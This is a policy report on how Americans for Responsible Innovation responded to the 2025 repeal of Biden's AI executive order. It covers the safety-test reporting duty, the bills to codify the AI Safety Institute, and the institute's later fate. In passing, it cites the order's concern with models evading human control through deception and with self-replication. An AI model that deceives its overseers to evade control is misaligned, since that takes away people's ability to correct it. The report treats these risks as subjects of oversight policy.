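# Americans for Responsible Innovation's response to the repeal of Executive Order 14110

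## What Executive Order 14110 required and what its repeal ended

Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, was President Joe Biden's main directive on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it assigned work to federal agencies, but it also required companies developing the most powerful AI models to give the government information about them, including safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US nonprofit that advocates policy on AI and other emerging technologies, noted in a statement that day that the requirement to share test results had ended. ARI called on Congress to legislate in other documents, some published before the repeal and some after.

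ARI was new at the time. Its president, Brad Carson, a former congressman, and its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. They launched it publicly on 6 March 2024 with *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024), in which they promised to work for policies that protect the public while fostering innovation. President Obama appointed Carson acting Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness in 2015, according to ARI's staff profile *Brad Carson*. ARI is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that US tax law allows to lobby far more freely than a charity. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists funders including Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving, Inclusive Abundance Action and individual donors, among them both founders. It also states that the group takes no money from for-profit corporations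 or from outside the United States.

### The reporting requirement

Section 4.2 of the Biden White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data that have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception. A model with these dangerous capabilities met the definition even if its developer had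 added safeguards to stop users from reaching them.

A definition like that is hard to apply before a model exists, because nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But a company can estimate in advance how much computing power a training run will take. The order therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions for the duty, and supplied interim ones until it did. Under the interim conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialized biology model can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

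Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, whether or not they were training anything. The interim threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, in a single data center with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster running at that capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs take longer because they fall short of it.

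Developers had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they protected those weights. Finally, they had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to submit any red-team results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

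Section 4.2 required only disclosure. It gave the government no power to delay or block a release, and its interim wording covered only tests that a company had already run. Owners of computing clusters had the simplest task, which was to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power.

### Why the Defense Production Act allowed it

A president needs legal authority to impose duties on private companies, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War era. Section 705, in Title VII of the Act, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. Congress has broadened the Act's definition of "national defense" over the years, and it now includes homeland security, energy production and space.

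The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs such industry surveys, explained the connection to AI in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. BIS argued that makers of military aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive with foreign rivals. It said the government must therefore know how many companies can build such models, whether the models are reliable enough for settings where an accident could kill someone, how well they resist attack, and what an adversary could do with them.

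Critics thought Biden had stretched an emergency law about military production by using it in peacetime to monitor a private industry, Charlie Bullock (2024) reported in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* for the Institute for Law & AI. When President George H.W. Bush renewed the Act in 1992, he had already objected that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". The government had mostly used the section for one-off surveys, including one of the AI industry in 1994, whereas Biden wanted reports that continued indefinitely.

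Bullock conceded that the policy was open to dispute but thought the legal objection was weak. The Act does not require a survey to end, and presidents of both parties have used its powers for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. He also pointed out that a lawsuit would probably have to come from one of the AI companies covered by the reporting duty, and none of them seemed to want one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of four times and to allow more time to answer questions. OpenAI asked for limits on what information BIS could collect and how BIS could use it.

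### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS first carried out the order through a single mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September 2024 it published a proposed rule that would have required any company planning a training run above 10^26 operations within the next six months to notify BIS by email each quarter. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any requests for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. Biology models, which had a lower threshold, would get a separate survey.

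According to the Federal Register notice, between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The notice also put all or virtually all models then in use below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and BIS had aimed the rule at future models.

Bullock still considered the proposed BIS rule potentially the most significant federal AI regulation to date, because it would have had legal force. AI companies were already sharing some safety information voluntarily, but they chose what to share and when. The rule would have let BIS choose the questions, and companies that ignored them could have faced civil and criminal penalties. Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version before long, unless the next administration scrapped it.

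BIS took comments on the rule until 11 October 2024, but appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn it. Bloomberg Law's *Early Trump AI Moves Come in a Complex Regulatory Landscape* (2025), written after Trump took office, still describes it as a proposed rule. By then, Trump had revoked the instruction that BIS wrote the rule to carry out.

### What ended in January 2025

Trump revoked the order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which he signed on 20 January. It cancelled 78 Biden-era actions, listing Executive Order 14110 as item (ggg). Trump's stated reasons concerned diversity programs, the border and climate policy, not AI. He also told the heads of two White House policy councils to review what agencies had done under the cancelled orders.

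Three days after the repeal, President Trump signed a second order, this one about AI alone. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan and required them to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110. As far as the law allowed, agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action the advisers found to conflict with the new policy of "global AI dominance".

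Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order, as Trump stated in a letter to the Speaker of the House, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Executive Order 14179 of 23 January set up a process for revoking actions taken under Biden's order, as Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025) correctly reported at the time, but did not revoke them all at once. Many accounts confuse the two orders. The OECD (2026), in its database of national AI policies, wrongly credits Executive Order 14179 with revoking both Biden's order and all actions taken under it.

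The repeal ended the reporting requirement on 20 January, because that continuing duty depended on the order. The power behind the requirement survived, because Congress had granted it in the Defense Production Act and the repeal did not change that law. The Commerce Department could still have sent AI companies a survey, but it no longer had a president's instruction to do so.

Agencies had already finished most of the tasks in Biden's order when it was revoked. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write its guidelines on AI safety and red-teaming. The Treasury had 150 days to report on how banks should handle AI-related cybersecurity risks, and the Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Revoking the order did not undo that work, although the review of 23 January could lead an agency to withdraw or change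 its guidance. The repeal did end the mandate for a few recurring tasks, such as a yearly assessment of the risks of AI in critical infrastructure.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), the federal body for testing advanced models, also outlasted the order. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST. Section 4.1 of Biden's order assigned NIST work on guidelines and testing but did not create the institute, and the repeal did not abolish it. Commerce renamed the institute in June 2025 and kept it running.

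### The case for repeal

The administration set out its case against Biden's order on 23 January in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). It argued that the order "imposes onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and that the requirements would stifle private innovation and so put American technological leadership at risk. The administration also wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", evidently a criticism of Biden's decision to make equity and civil rights one of the order's eight guiding principles.

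The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, had made a similar case three months before the repeal. It asked BIS to withdraw the proposed rule, a narrower request than revoking the whole order, but it also objected to the order itself. It argued that Biden had misused the Defense Production Act and that the reports would burden developers, could stifle innovation and would put proprietary business information at risk.

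The paperwork involved in the reporting requirement does little to support this criticism. BIS put the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents, which were some of the richest companies in the world. The worry that the reports might lead to further regulation has a stronger basis. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive", and it reserved the right to ask about more than the topics it listed. Elsewhere in the order, Biden had told officials to take steps toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. Bullock, who favored the rule, called it "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models", meaning the most capable models of the day. Its opponents also saw it as a first step, and they did not want more regulation to follow.

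### An order and a statute

ARI's case for legislation rests on how easily the order was repealed. An executive order is a president's directive, chiefly to the executive branch, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, a briefing for members of Congress, describes such orders as flexible and powerful but potentially impermanent for this reason. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto, and its opponents must persuade Congress to repeal it.

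LawAI, the institute that published Bullock's analysis, also noted in a commentary on a later order that a president generally cannot override state laws by executive order, while Congress can override some of them by passing a law.

The statute behind the reporting requirement only permitted the government to ask for information. Biden's order directed the government to ask, and a successor could revoke that order. The AI Safety Institute was similarly exposed because one Secretary of Commerce had set it up and another could reshape or close it. Codifying either would mean writing it into a law that a new president could not revoke on the first day in office. This would not guarantee results, since an administration could enforce the law weakly and Congress could underfund the agency, but the legal duty would remain.

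Congress had passed no such law when Trump took office. That June, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that there was still no federal legislation giving the government broad authority to regulate AI. When Trump addressed the risks of advanced models in June 2026, he also used an executive order. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, but its oversight of advanced models is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) pointed out that any regulation would have to come from Congress.

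## ARI's press statements in January and February 2025

ARI put out three short press statements in the month after Trump took office: one on the repeal, one on his second AI order, and one on reported firings at NIST. ARI neither attacked nor praised Trump in the first two, but it opposed the firings in the third.

### 20 January: the repeal

Chris MacKenzie wrote for ARI, in *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, that Trump had rolled back the framework for federal agencies' work on AI without offering an immediate replacement. In the short term, MacKenzie wrote, the repeal ended the requirement that frontier model developers share safety test results with the government. He added that Biden's order had assigned work to more than 50 federal entities. Much of this work was research, reports and internal guidance, which he called "projects largely completed in the year since the EO's enactment".

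The only opinion in the statement was a hopeful one from Gastfriend, ARI's executive director. He said that even without Biden's order there was "a strong foundation for Trump to advance American AI policy", dating back to "Trump's first AI executive order four years ago". (Trump signed his first AI order in 2019, about six years earlier.) Gastfriend said the repeal's effect on agencies' work would depend on what Trump told them to do next.

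Other accounts from that week, including Axios (2025), support both of ARI's factual points. *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, also notes that the public knew little about how the confidential exchanges between companies and the government had worked in practice, which makes it hard to judge how much the government lost.

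In its statement, ARI did not say whether ending the reporting requirement made anyone less safe or whether Trump should have repealed the order. It also did not mention the AI Safety Institute or ask Congress for anything. MacKenzie's remark about completed projects was accurate, but it applied to the agencies' assignments, not to the reporting requirement.

### How other groups reacted

Some advocacy groups were much angrier. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, issued *STATEMENT* the same day. In it, Alondra Nelson, who had been acting head of the White House science office under Biden, called the repeal "self-defeating for our country and dangerous for our people and the world". She picked out the same provision as ARI, asking whether it had been too much to expect AI developers to be open about their safety testing. In *Trump Revokes Biden's EO on AI, Increasing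 Risk to Americans*, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, called the repeal a "giant handout to Trump's new techbro friends".

Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech (2025), which campaigns against abuses by technology companies, said Biden's order had protected Americans from AI fraud, housing discrimination and unsafe medical tools. The privacy group EPIC (2025) called Trump's approach "irresponsible" on 31 January, but wrongly said that the order of 23 January had overturned Biden's.

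The reaction closest to ARI's came from Alexandra Reeve Givens, chief executive of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. Like Gastfriend, she presented the repeal as a smaller change than it appeared. She told the trade publication MeriTalk that agencies' work under the order was largely in line with Trump's first-term priorities, and she told the Associated Press that the order's work "is completed, whether or not it's rescinded". Givens put more weight than Gastfriend on people's rights and safety, and she urged continued responsible use of AI with or without the order.

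Americans for Prosperity, whose sister foundation had opposed the BIS rule, called the repeal a "decisive move toward empowering American innovation" (The Washington Times, 2025), but ARI offered no similar praise.

ARI said nothing about Congress that day. Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress did not ask for a law to replace the order either, nor did Givens in the remarks that MeriTalk published. Both groups condemned the repeal, but ARI did not.

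### 23 January: the second order

Three days later, Trump signed the order that set up a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. In *Trump Issues AI Executive Order*, MacKenzie quoted Gastfriend calling it "a placeholder until the Administration has a chance to develop a full strategy". Gastfriend said agencies "had already frozen work" on the previous administration's AI policies, so the new instruction "shouldn't come as a surprise".

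The subheading of this statement overstated the order's scope. It described the order as requiring agencies to freeze the AI work Biden had initiated, but the order targeted only work that conflicted with Trump's new policy, as MacKenzie's first paragraph made clear. ARI again offered no verdict and did not name any Biden-era work it wanted to keep.

The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that ARI "appeared supportive of Trump's move", which goes further than the text. Gastfriend said that Trump's top priority was "out-innovating the rest of the world", which describes the president's aim without endorsing the order. The Associated Press article *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) used the same remarks more neutrally, placing them after criticism from Nelson, who called the order "backward looking" because it told agencies to review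 programs that were already helping people.

Gastfriend gave no examples of frozen work, and ARI's policy staff soon described a more mixed situation. In ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, written between 23 and 29 January, David Robusto explained that a separate regulatory freeze had stopped agencies from advancing unfinished rules. The freeze covered the proposed BIS rule on frontier models and a proposed rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers training large AI models on US hardware. But Robusto expected the AI Safety Institute's staff to keep working unless Trump directed otherwise. He also thought a pilot program giving researchers shared computing power and data would probably continue its existing projects, though it might not accept new ones.

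Robusto called the repeal's immediate impact "limited". He thought finished reports and tools would probably survive, while guidelines, programs and regulations were more vulnerable. Trump had not eliminated the AI Safety Institute, but Robusto warned most strongly against doing so, writing that it would "create a vacuum" that harmed both industry and the public. He expected the administration to at least rename the institute, which it did that June.

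His colleague Iskandar Haykel came closer to saying what was lost in the repeal in *Want Insight into AI Policy Under President Trump?*, written in the same few days, before the confirmation hearing of Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for Secretary of Commerce. Haykel argued that, with the reporting requirement gone, the institute's voluntary testing agreements with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were the only independent way for the public to learn about the risks of frontier models before their release. He called preserving that visibility "critical" to public safety and national security, and suggested that senators ask Lutnick whether he agreed.

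Even so, Haykel did not call the repeal a mistake or ask Congress to restore the requirement. Robusto mentioned that lawmakers of both parties had sponsored bills to authorize the institute, but he did not urge Congress to pass one. These two articles are the most critical ARI statements known from that week, although a harsher social media post would be easy to miss.

ARI's Doug Calidas also made mild comments on 30 January, in the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025). Discussing AI tools that discriminate, he said that developers already had good reason to remove bias from their products, and that federal standards could help them do it "more effectively for less money".

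### Why ARI may have been mild

ARI's press statements are good evidence of what it was willing to say in public when it issued them, but not of what it told officials or members of Congress in private. ARI did not explain the tone of its statements, so any explanation of it is an inference.

ARI may have credited Trump's first term with the "strong foundation" and avoided attacking his first week because it wanted a hearing from the new administration. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in November 2024 ARI was gathering signatures to have Elon Musk appointed as Trump's special adviser on AI. Satya Thallam, then ARI's senior vice president of government affairs, said that no one was better placed than Musk to help the administration with the technology. On 30 January 2025, ten days after the repeal, ARI endorsed five of Trump's appointees, including Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the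 nominee to run the White House science office. MacKenzie reports in *ARI Endorses Trump Tech Appointees* that Carson, ARI's president, called them "ready to confront the risks".

A simpler explanation is that ARI's leaders thought the repeal changed little. Robusto said roughly that, and so did Givens at CDT. This probably explains much of the tone, but it does not explain well how ARI treated the reporting requirement. Haykel clearly thought that seeing test results before release mattered a great deal, yet ARI's 20 January statement mentioned the loss of the requirement without comment. Both explanations could be true, and the public record does not show how much weight each deserves.

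### 19 February: the reported firings at NIST

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 probationary employees, mostly recent hires, whom the government can dismiss more easily than other staff. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers, along with 57% of the staff handling manufacturing incentives and 67% of the research and development staff at CHIPS for America, the program that subsidizes US semiconductor production. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar figure, up to roughly 500, but said officials had not made a final decision. NIST had about 3,400 employees, so the cuts would have removed around one in seven.

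ARI responded the same day. In *ARI Opposes Firing of NIST Staff*, MacKenzie wrote that the firings would probably cut staff by more than 50% in some offices, including the AI Safety Institute and CHIPS for America. Axios's figures support this for the CHIPS program. The estimate may have been too low for the institute because, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), nearly all of its staff were probationary.

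Carson was blunter than Gastfriend had been in January. He said that losing so many technical employees would "gravely undermine our ability to ensure America leads in AI" and that cutting costs at NIST was "a gift to China". Meyer (2025) reported in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, instead warned that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for spotting nuclear and biological risks from AI.

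The Senate had confirmed Lutnick as Secretary of Commerce the day before. ARI had endorsed him less than three weeks earlier, partly because he had stressed standard setting at his hearing. ARI still opposed the cuts, which suggests it was at least somewhat willing to criticize the administration. However, Carson named neither Trump nor Lutnick, and both men might accept an argument about beating China.

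This was the first of the three statements to mention legislation. MacKenzie noted that ARI had previously called for a law authorizing the institute, but he did not renew the request. MacKenzie's undated release from about the same time, *AI Innovators Alliance Calls on Trump to Support AISI, NIST*, publicized a letter to the administration from more than 20 technology entrepreneurs. In the release, Gastfriend argued that the institute was "squarely on the pro-innovation side".

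### How many people left NIST

The firings were much smaller than the reports had suggested. On Monday, 3 March, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, 42 of them in the CHIPS offices. Axios (2025) reported that the 73 included no technical staff, whose loss Carson had feared most. One dismissed employee, however, said that two-thirds of the CHIPS program's staff had lost their jobs that day, according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025). The Foundation for American Innovation wrote on 6 March that the threat to the AI Safety Institute "did not come to fruition".

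Some of the dismissals did not last. In mid-March, a federal judge in Maryland temporarily ordered several agencies, including NIST, to offer fired probationary employees their jobs back, AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025) reported. The White House appealed. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) says a court later ruled that the government's mass firings of probationary staff were illegal but did not require agencies to reinstate many of the people affected.

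NIST nevertheless lost more people over the year than the February reports had predicted. Zhang found from federal personnel data that more than 700 left in 2025 and that the agency shrank by 17%. None of them was formally laid off. About 80 took a deferred resignation offer, which let employees resign and stay on full pay for some months. The data do not show how many of those who left worked at the AI Safety Institute.

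The departures affected NIST's technical work. The director of its Information Technology Laboratory said the lab had lost about 89 people in a year and was down to 289, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The manager of NIST's encryption-testing program said his team had shortened its backlog despite the losses but would have been much further ahead without them.

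## Letters and comments asking for the AI Safety Institute to be put into law

By late July 2024, almost six months before the repeal, ARI was asking Congress to put the AI Safety Institute into law. It did so mainly through two coalition letters that year, which it led with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a technology trade association. The request had support in both parties, but the two bills that would have granted it had expired by the time Trump took office.

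### The coalition letters

ARI and ITI sent the first letter on 29 July 2024 to the senior Democrat and Republican on both the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. Two days later, the Senate committee was due to consider a bill authorizing the institute. Gastfriend (2024) announced in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* that more than 45 organizations had signed the letter. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, as well as groups that campaign on the dangers of advanced AI, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

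The signers argued that many companies were holding back from AI because they worried about the risks, and that voluntary standards from the institute would reassure them. They said the standards would help most in industries outside technology, where companies could not afford to develop their own tests. They also stressed that NIST had no regulatory power and that more than 200 organizations had joined a consortium to help the institute write its guidelines. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* quotes their warning that without such a body the country "risks ceding leadership to other countries". The signers did not mention the coming election or the chance that a new president might close the institute.

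In October the coalition wrote again, this time with more than 60 signers, to ask Congress to act before the end of the year. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, Carson called authorization "an easy, bipartisan step forward" and "the single most important AI policy" that lawmakers could pass in the time left. Jason Oxman, ITI's chief executive, said that a permanent authorization would provide "certainty" about the institute's role.

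### What the two bills would have done

The Senate bill was S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, and the House bill was H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Both would have required NIST to maintain a body for AI testing and standards, but neither would have required a company to hand over a model or its test results.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), in the version the committee sent to the full Senate, would have given NIST 90 days to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". The institute's mission would have been to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems, and it could have used only public or voluntarily provided information. Companies could have marked what they shared as confidential, so that only they and the institute could see it. Other agencies and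 the public might have received aggregated data with identifying details removed. The bill stated that it gave NIST's director no new enforcement power.

The part of S. 4178 most focused on security was a separate testing program that NIST and the Department of Energy would have run together. They would have had to prioritize security vulnerabilities, including AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own and threats from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They could have used classified facilities at the national laboratories. But participation would have been voluntary for developers, and the program would have ended after seven years.

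The committee had narrowed the institute's role before approving the bill. The version of S. 4178 that Senator Maria Cantwell introduced in April 2024 gave the institute its own director and had it work with partners to perform regular capability evaluations. The committee's version did not specify who would lead the institute and referred to "supporting" red-teaming.

H.R. 9497 would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" under the head of NIST or a designee, but set no deadline for creating it. In *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, Tsalidis and Klein (2024) compared this House bill (AIARA) with the Senate's (FAIIA) for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. They preferred the House bill's broader mission, which covered the science of measuring AI safety and security, and its requirement for yearly reports to Congress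 on the center's budget, goals and priorities. The House bill would also have required the head of NIST to assess how AI might threaten national security or the economy. They found the Senate bill more specific about testing standards and defending AI systems from attack.

Their main criticism of both bills was that relying on voluntary cooperation would probably limit what the new body could achieve. They wanted it to test models directly, because it could offer expertise that companies were unlikely to have. The reliance on voluntary cooperation probably helps explain why ARI's coalition was so broad, since a company could support either bill without accepting any new duty.

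The bills also left out the requirement to report safety test results, so Trump could still have ended it on his first day in office even if Congress had passed either bill in 2024.

### How the bills ended

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9497 on 11 September 2024, two days after its introduction. It did so by voice vote, which leaves no record of whether any member opposed the bill. The committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists ARI, ITI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the bill's endorsers. The bill went no further, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*.

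S. 4178 had nine Senate sponsors, four of them Republicans. The Commerce Committee formally sent it to the full Senate on 18 December 2024. The next day, Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) described supporters "across the political divide" who wanted NIST to continue its AI work. But neither chamber held a floor vote on its bill before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so both bills expired 17 days before Trump repealed Biden's order.

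The Senate committee had amended the bill to bar organizations controlled by certain foreign governments from using the institute's resources, and to prohibit certain policies on the use of AI. Tsalidis and Klein objected to a separate restriction on working with China, which they feared would block useful technical exchanges on safety.

### MacKenzie's prediction

ARI's spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, gave a more political reason for urgency than the letters had. He told the news site TechCrunch in October 2024 that a president who repealed Biden's order "would dismantle the AISI", and Trump had promised to repeal the order.

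MacKenzie was applying ARI's general argument for a statute, which is that a new president can cancel a predecessor's orders. But Biden's order had not created the institute. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* points out that Biden also gave the institute responsibilities that same month in a national security memorandum on AI. Repealing the order could therefore remove some of the institute's tasks, but closing it would take a separate decision by Trump.

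### The institute after the repeal

MacKenzie's prediction, taken literally, was wrong, because Trump's administration kept the institute. It largely escaped the NIST firings reported in February 2025, and that June Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Congress then funded it with up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, although no law yet required it to exist. The center signed further testing agreements in May 2026.

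The center's leadership was less stable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had also stopped publishing its safety findings on particular AI systems, and in August Congress had begun asking why.

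A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center about six months before. Both news stories rely on unnamed officials, so the details are uncertain, but both describe the White House taking a more direct role.

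Critics told the Associated Press that this could politicize the center's work and that officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### What a law would have protected

These events refute MacKenzie's claim that repealing the order would end the institute. They support a weaker version of ARI's argument, that the institute would survive but its mission and independence would depend on the president. Within two years of the repeal, the administration had changed the institute's name twice and fired one of its directors, and it was reportedly moving senior staff closer to the White House.

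However, the 2024 bills would have prevented only some of these changes. S. 4178 would have set the institute's name and mission in law and placed it inside NIST. To change any of these, an administration would have had to get Congress to amend the law, or ignore it. Moving the whole institute into the White House would have been much harder.

Neither bill offered much protection for the center's leadership. S. 4178 did not specify a leader, and H.R. 9497 gave the job to the head of NIST or a designee, much like the arrangement after Fall's resignation. The bills required reports to Congress, but these did not have to include test results for individual models, so the center could still have stopped publishing those results. The bills also probably would not have stopped staff from reporting informally to White House officials while remaining NIST employees.

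The bills ARI supported in 2024 would have secured the institute's existence, but Trump kept the institute and changed other aspects of it. A law could have gone further, for instance by giving the director a fixed term or requiring the center to publish its findings. ARI's case for a statute therefore depends heavily on the statute's provisions.

### ARI's comment on the AI Action Plan

The White House invited public comments on the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered on 23 January. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) submitted 26 recommendations on 14 March, less than eight weeks after the repeal. They range from vocational training to battery chemistry, and four directly concern testing and reporting.

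Recommendation 1 was to empower the AI Safety Institute to protect national security. ARI wanted the institute to assess regularly how advances in AI were changing the risks, especially from biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also wanted the institute to evaluate foreign models, such as DeepSeek's R1, to judge how far ahead the United States was. The findings would go directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office where appropriate. Informing the White House is different from being supervised by it, but the proposal shows that ARI did not consider close contact between the two a problem in itself.

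Recommendation 20 concerned the institute's other role, making AI reliable enough for businesses to adopt widely. ARI called trustworthy AI "a nonpartisan research goal" and asked for enough funding to attract top technical staff. It noted that China had set up a similar body with talented researchers.

Only recommendation 2 would have imposed a duty on frontier developers concerning dangerous capabilities. It would have required companies that built state-of-the-art models and held government contracts to demonstrate robust safeguards against their systems being used to create weapons of mass destruction. ARI suggested that the government could check this with an existing test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Scale AI developed with the Center for AI Safety. The government could write the condition into its contracts without a new law. But a developer could avoid the duty by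 declining government work, whereas Biden's reporting requirement had applied to every company above the computing threshold.

In Recommendation 21, ARI proposed a voluntary, confidential system through which companies could tell policymakers about dangerous or harmful behavior by AI. This was much weaker than the mandatory reporting that Trump had ended, which applied even if nothing had gone wrong. ARI did not ask the administration to restore that requirement.

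ARI also did not ask for the institute to be put into law, which had been its main request the previous year. One likely reason is that it was writing to the executive branch and, by its own account, had focused on steps that agencies could begin in 2025. But the comment also urged the administration to support several bills in Congress, including one on foreign access to cloud computing and one on sexual deepfakes, so this reason is incomplete. It explains even less well why ARI did not ask for the reporting requirement to be restored, since the administration could have done that without Congress by using the Defense Production Act again.

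ARI may have judged that the administration would not reinstate a requirement it had just revoked, and chosen proposals that fitted Trump's stated priorities. But its tone had sharpened slightly since January. In MacKenzie's release about the comment, *ARI Urges Administration to Pursue Proactive AI Agenda*, Gastfriend warned that "a hands off approach" would risk repeating the mistakes of social media policy.

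### The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026

Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell revived their bill on 26 February 2026 as S. 3952, with one more sponsor from each party. Carson endorsed it the same day. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of supporters' statements from Young's office, quotes him as saying that the bill "strengthens the partnerships needed to power American innovation". He also praised its support for NIST standards and testing at the national laboratories, but did not mention Biden's order or the need to protect CAISI from a future president. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, put more emphasis on codifying federal standards and testing, and asked Congress to follow the bill with legislation on AI's effects on workers and families.

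The new bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would put CAISI into law under that name and keep it within NIST. The mission and the joint testing program with the Department of Energy are the same as in 2024, including the program's seven-year limit. CAISI itself would have no expiry date. The bill adds several tasks, including helping federal agencies run their own AI evaluations and examining safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or radiological threats. Other new tasks, such as listing the occupations that most need trained workers, have little to do with safety testing.

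S. 3952 would leave testing voluntary and give NIST no new enforcement power. It would make CAISI harder to abolish but, like the 2024 bills, would not restore the reporting requirement.

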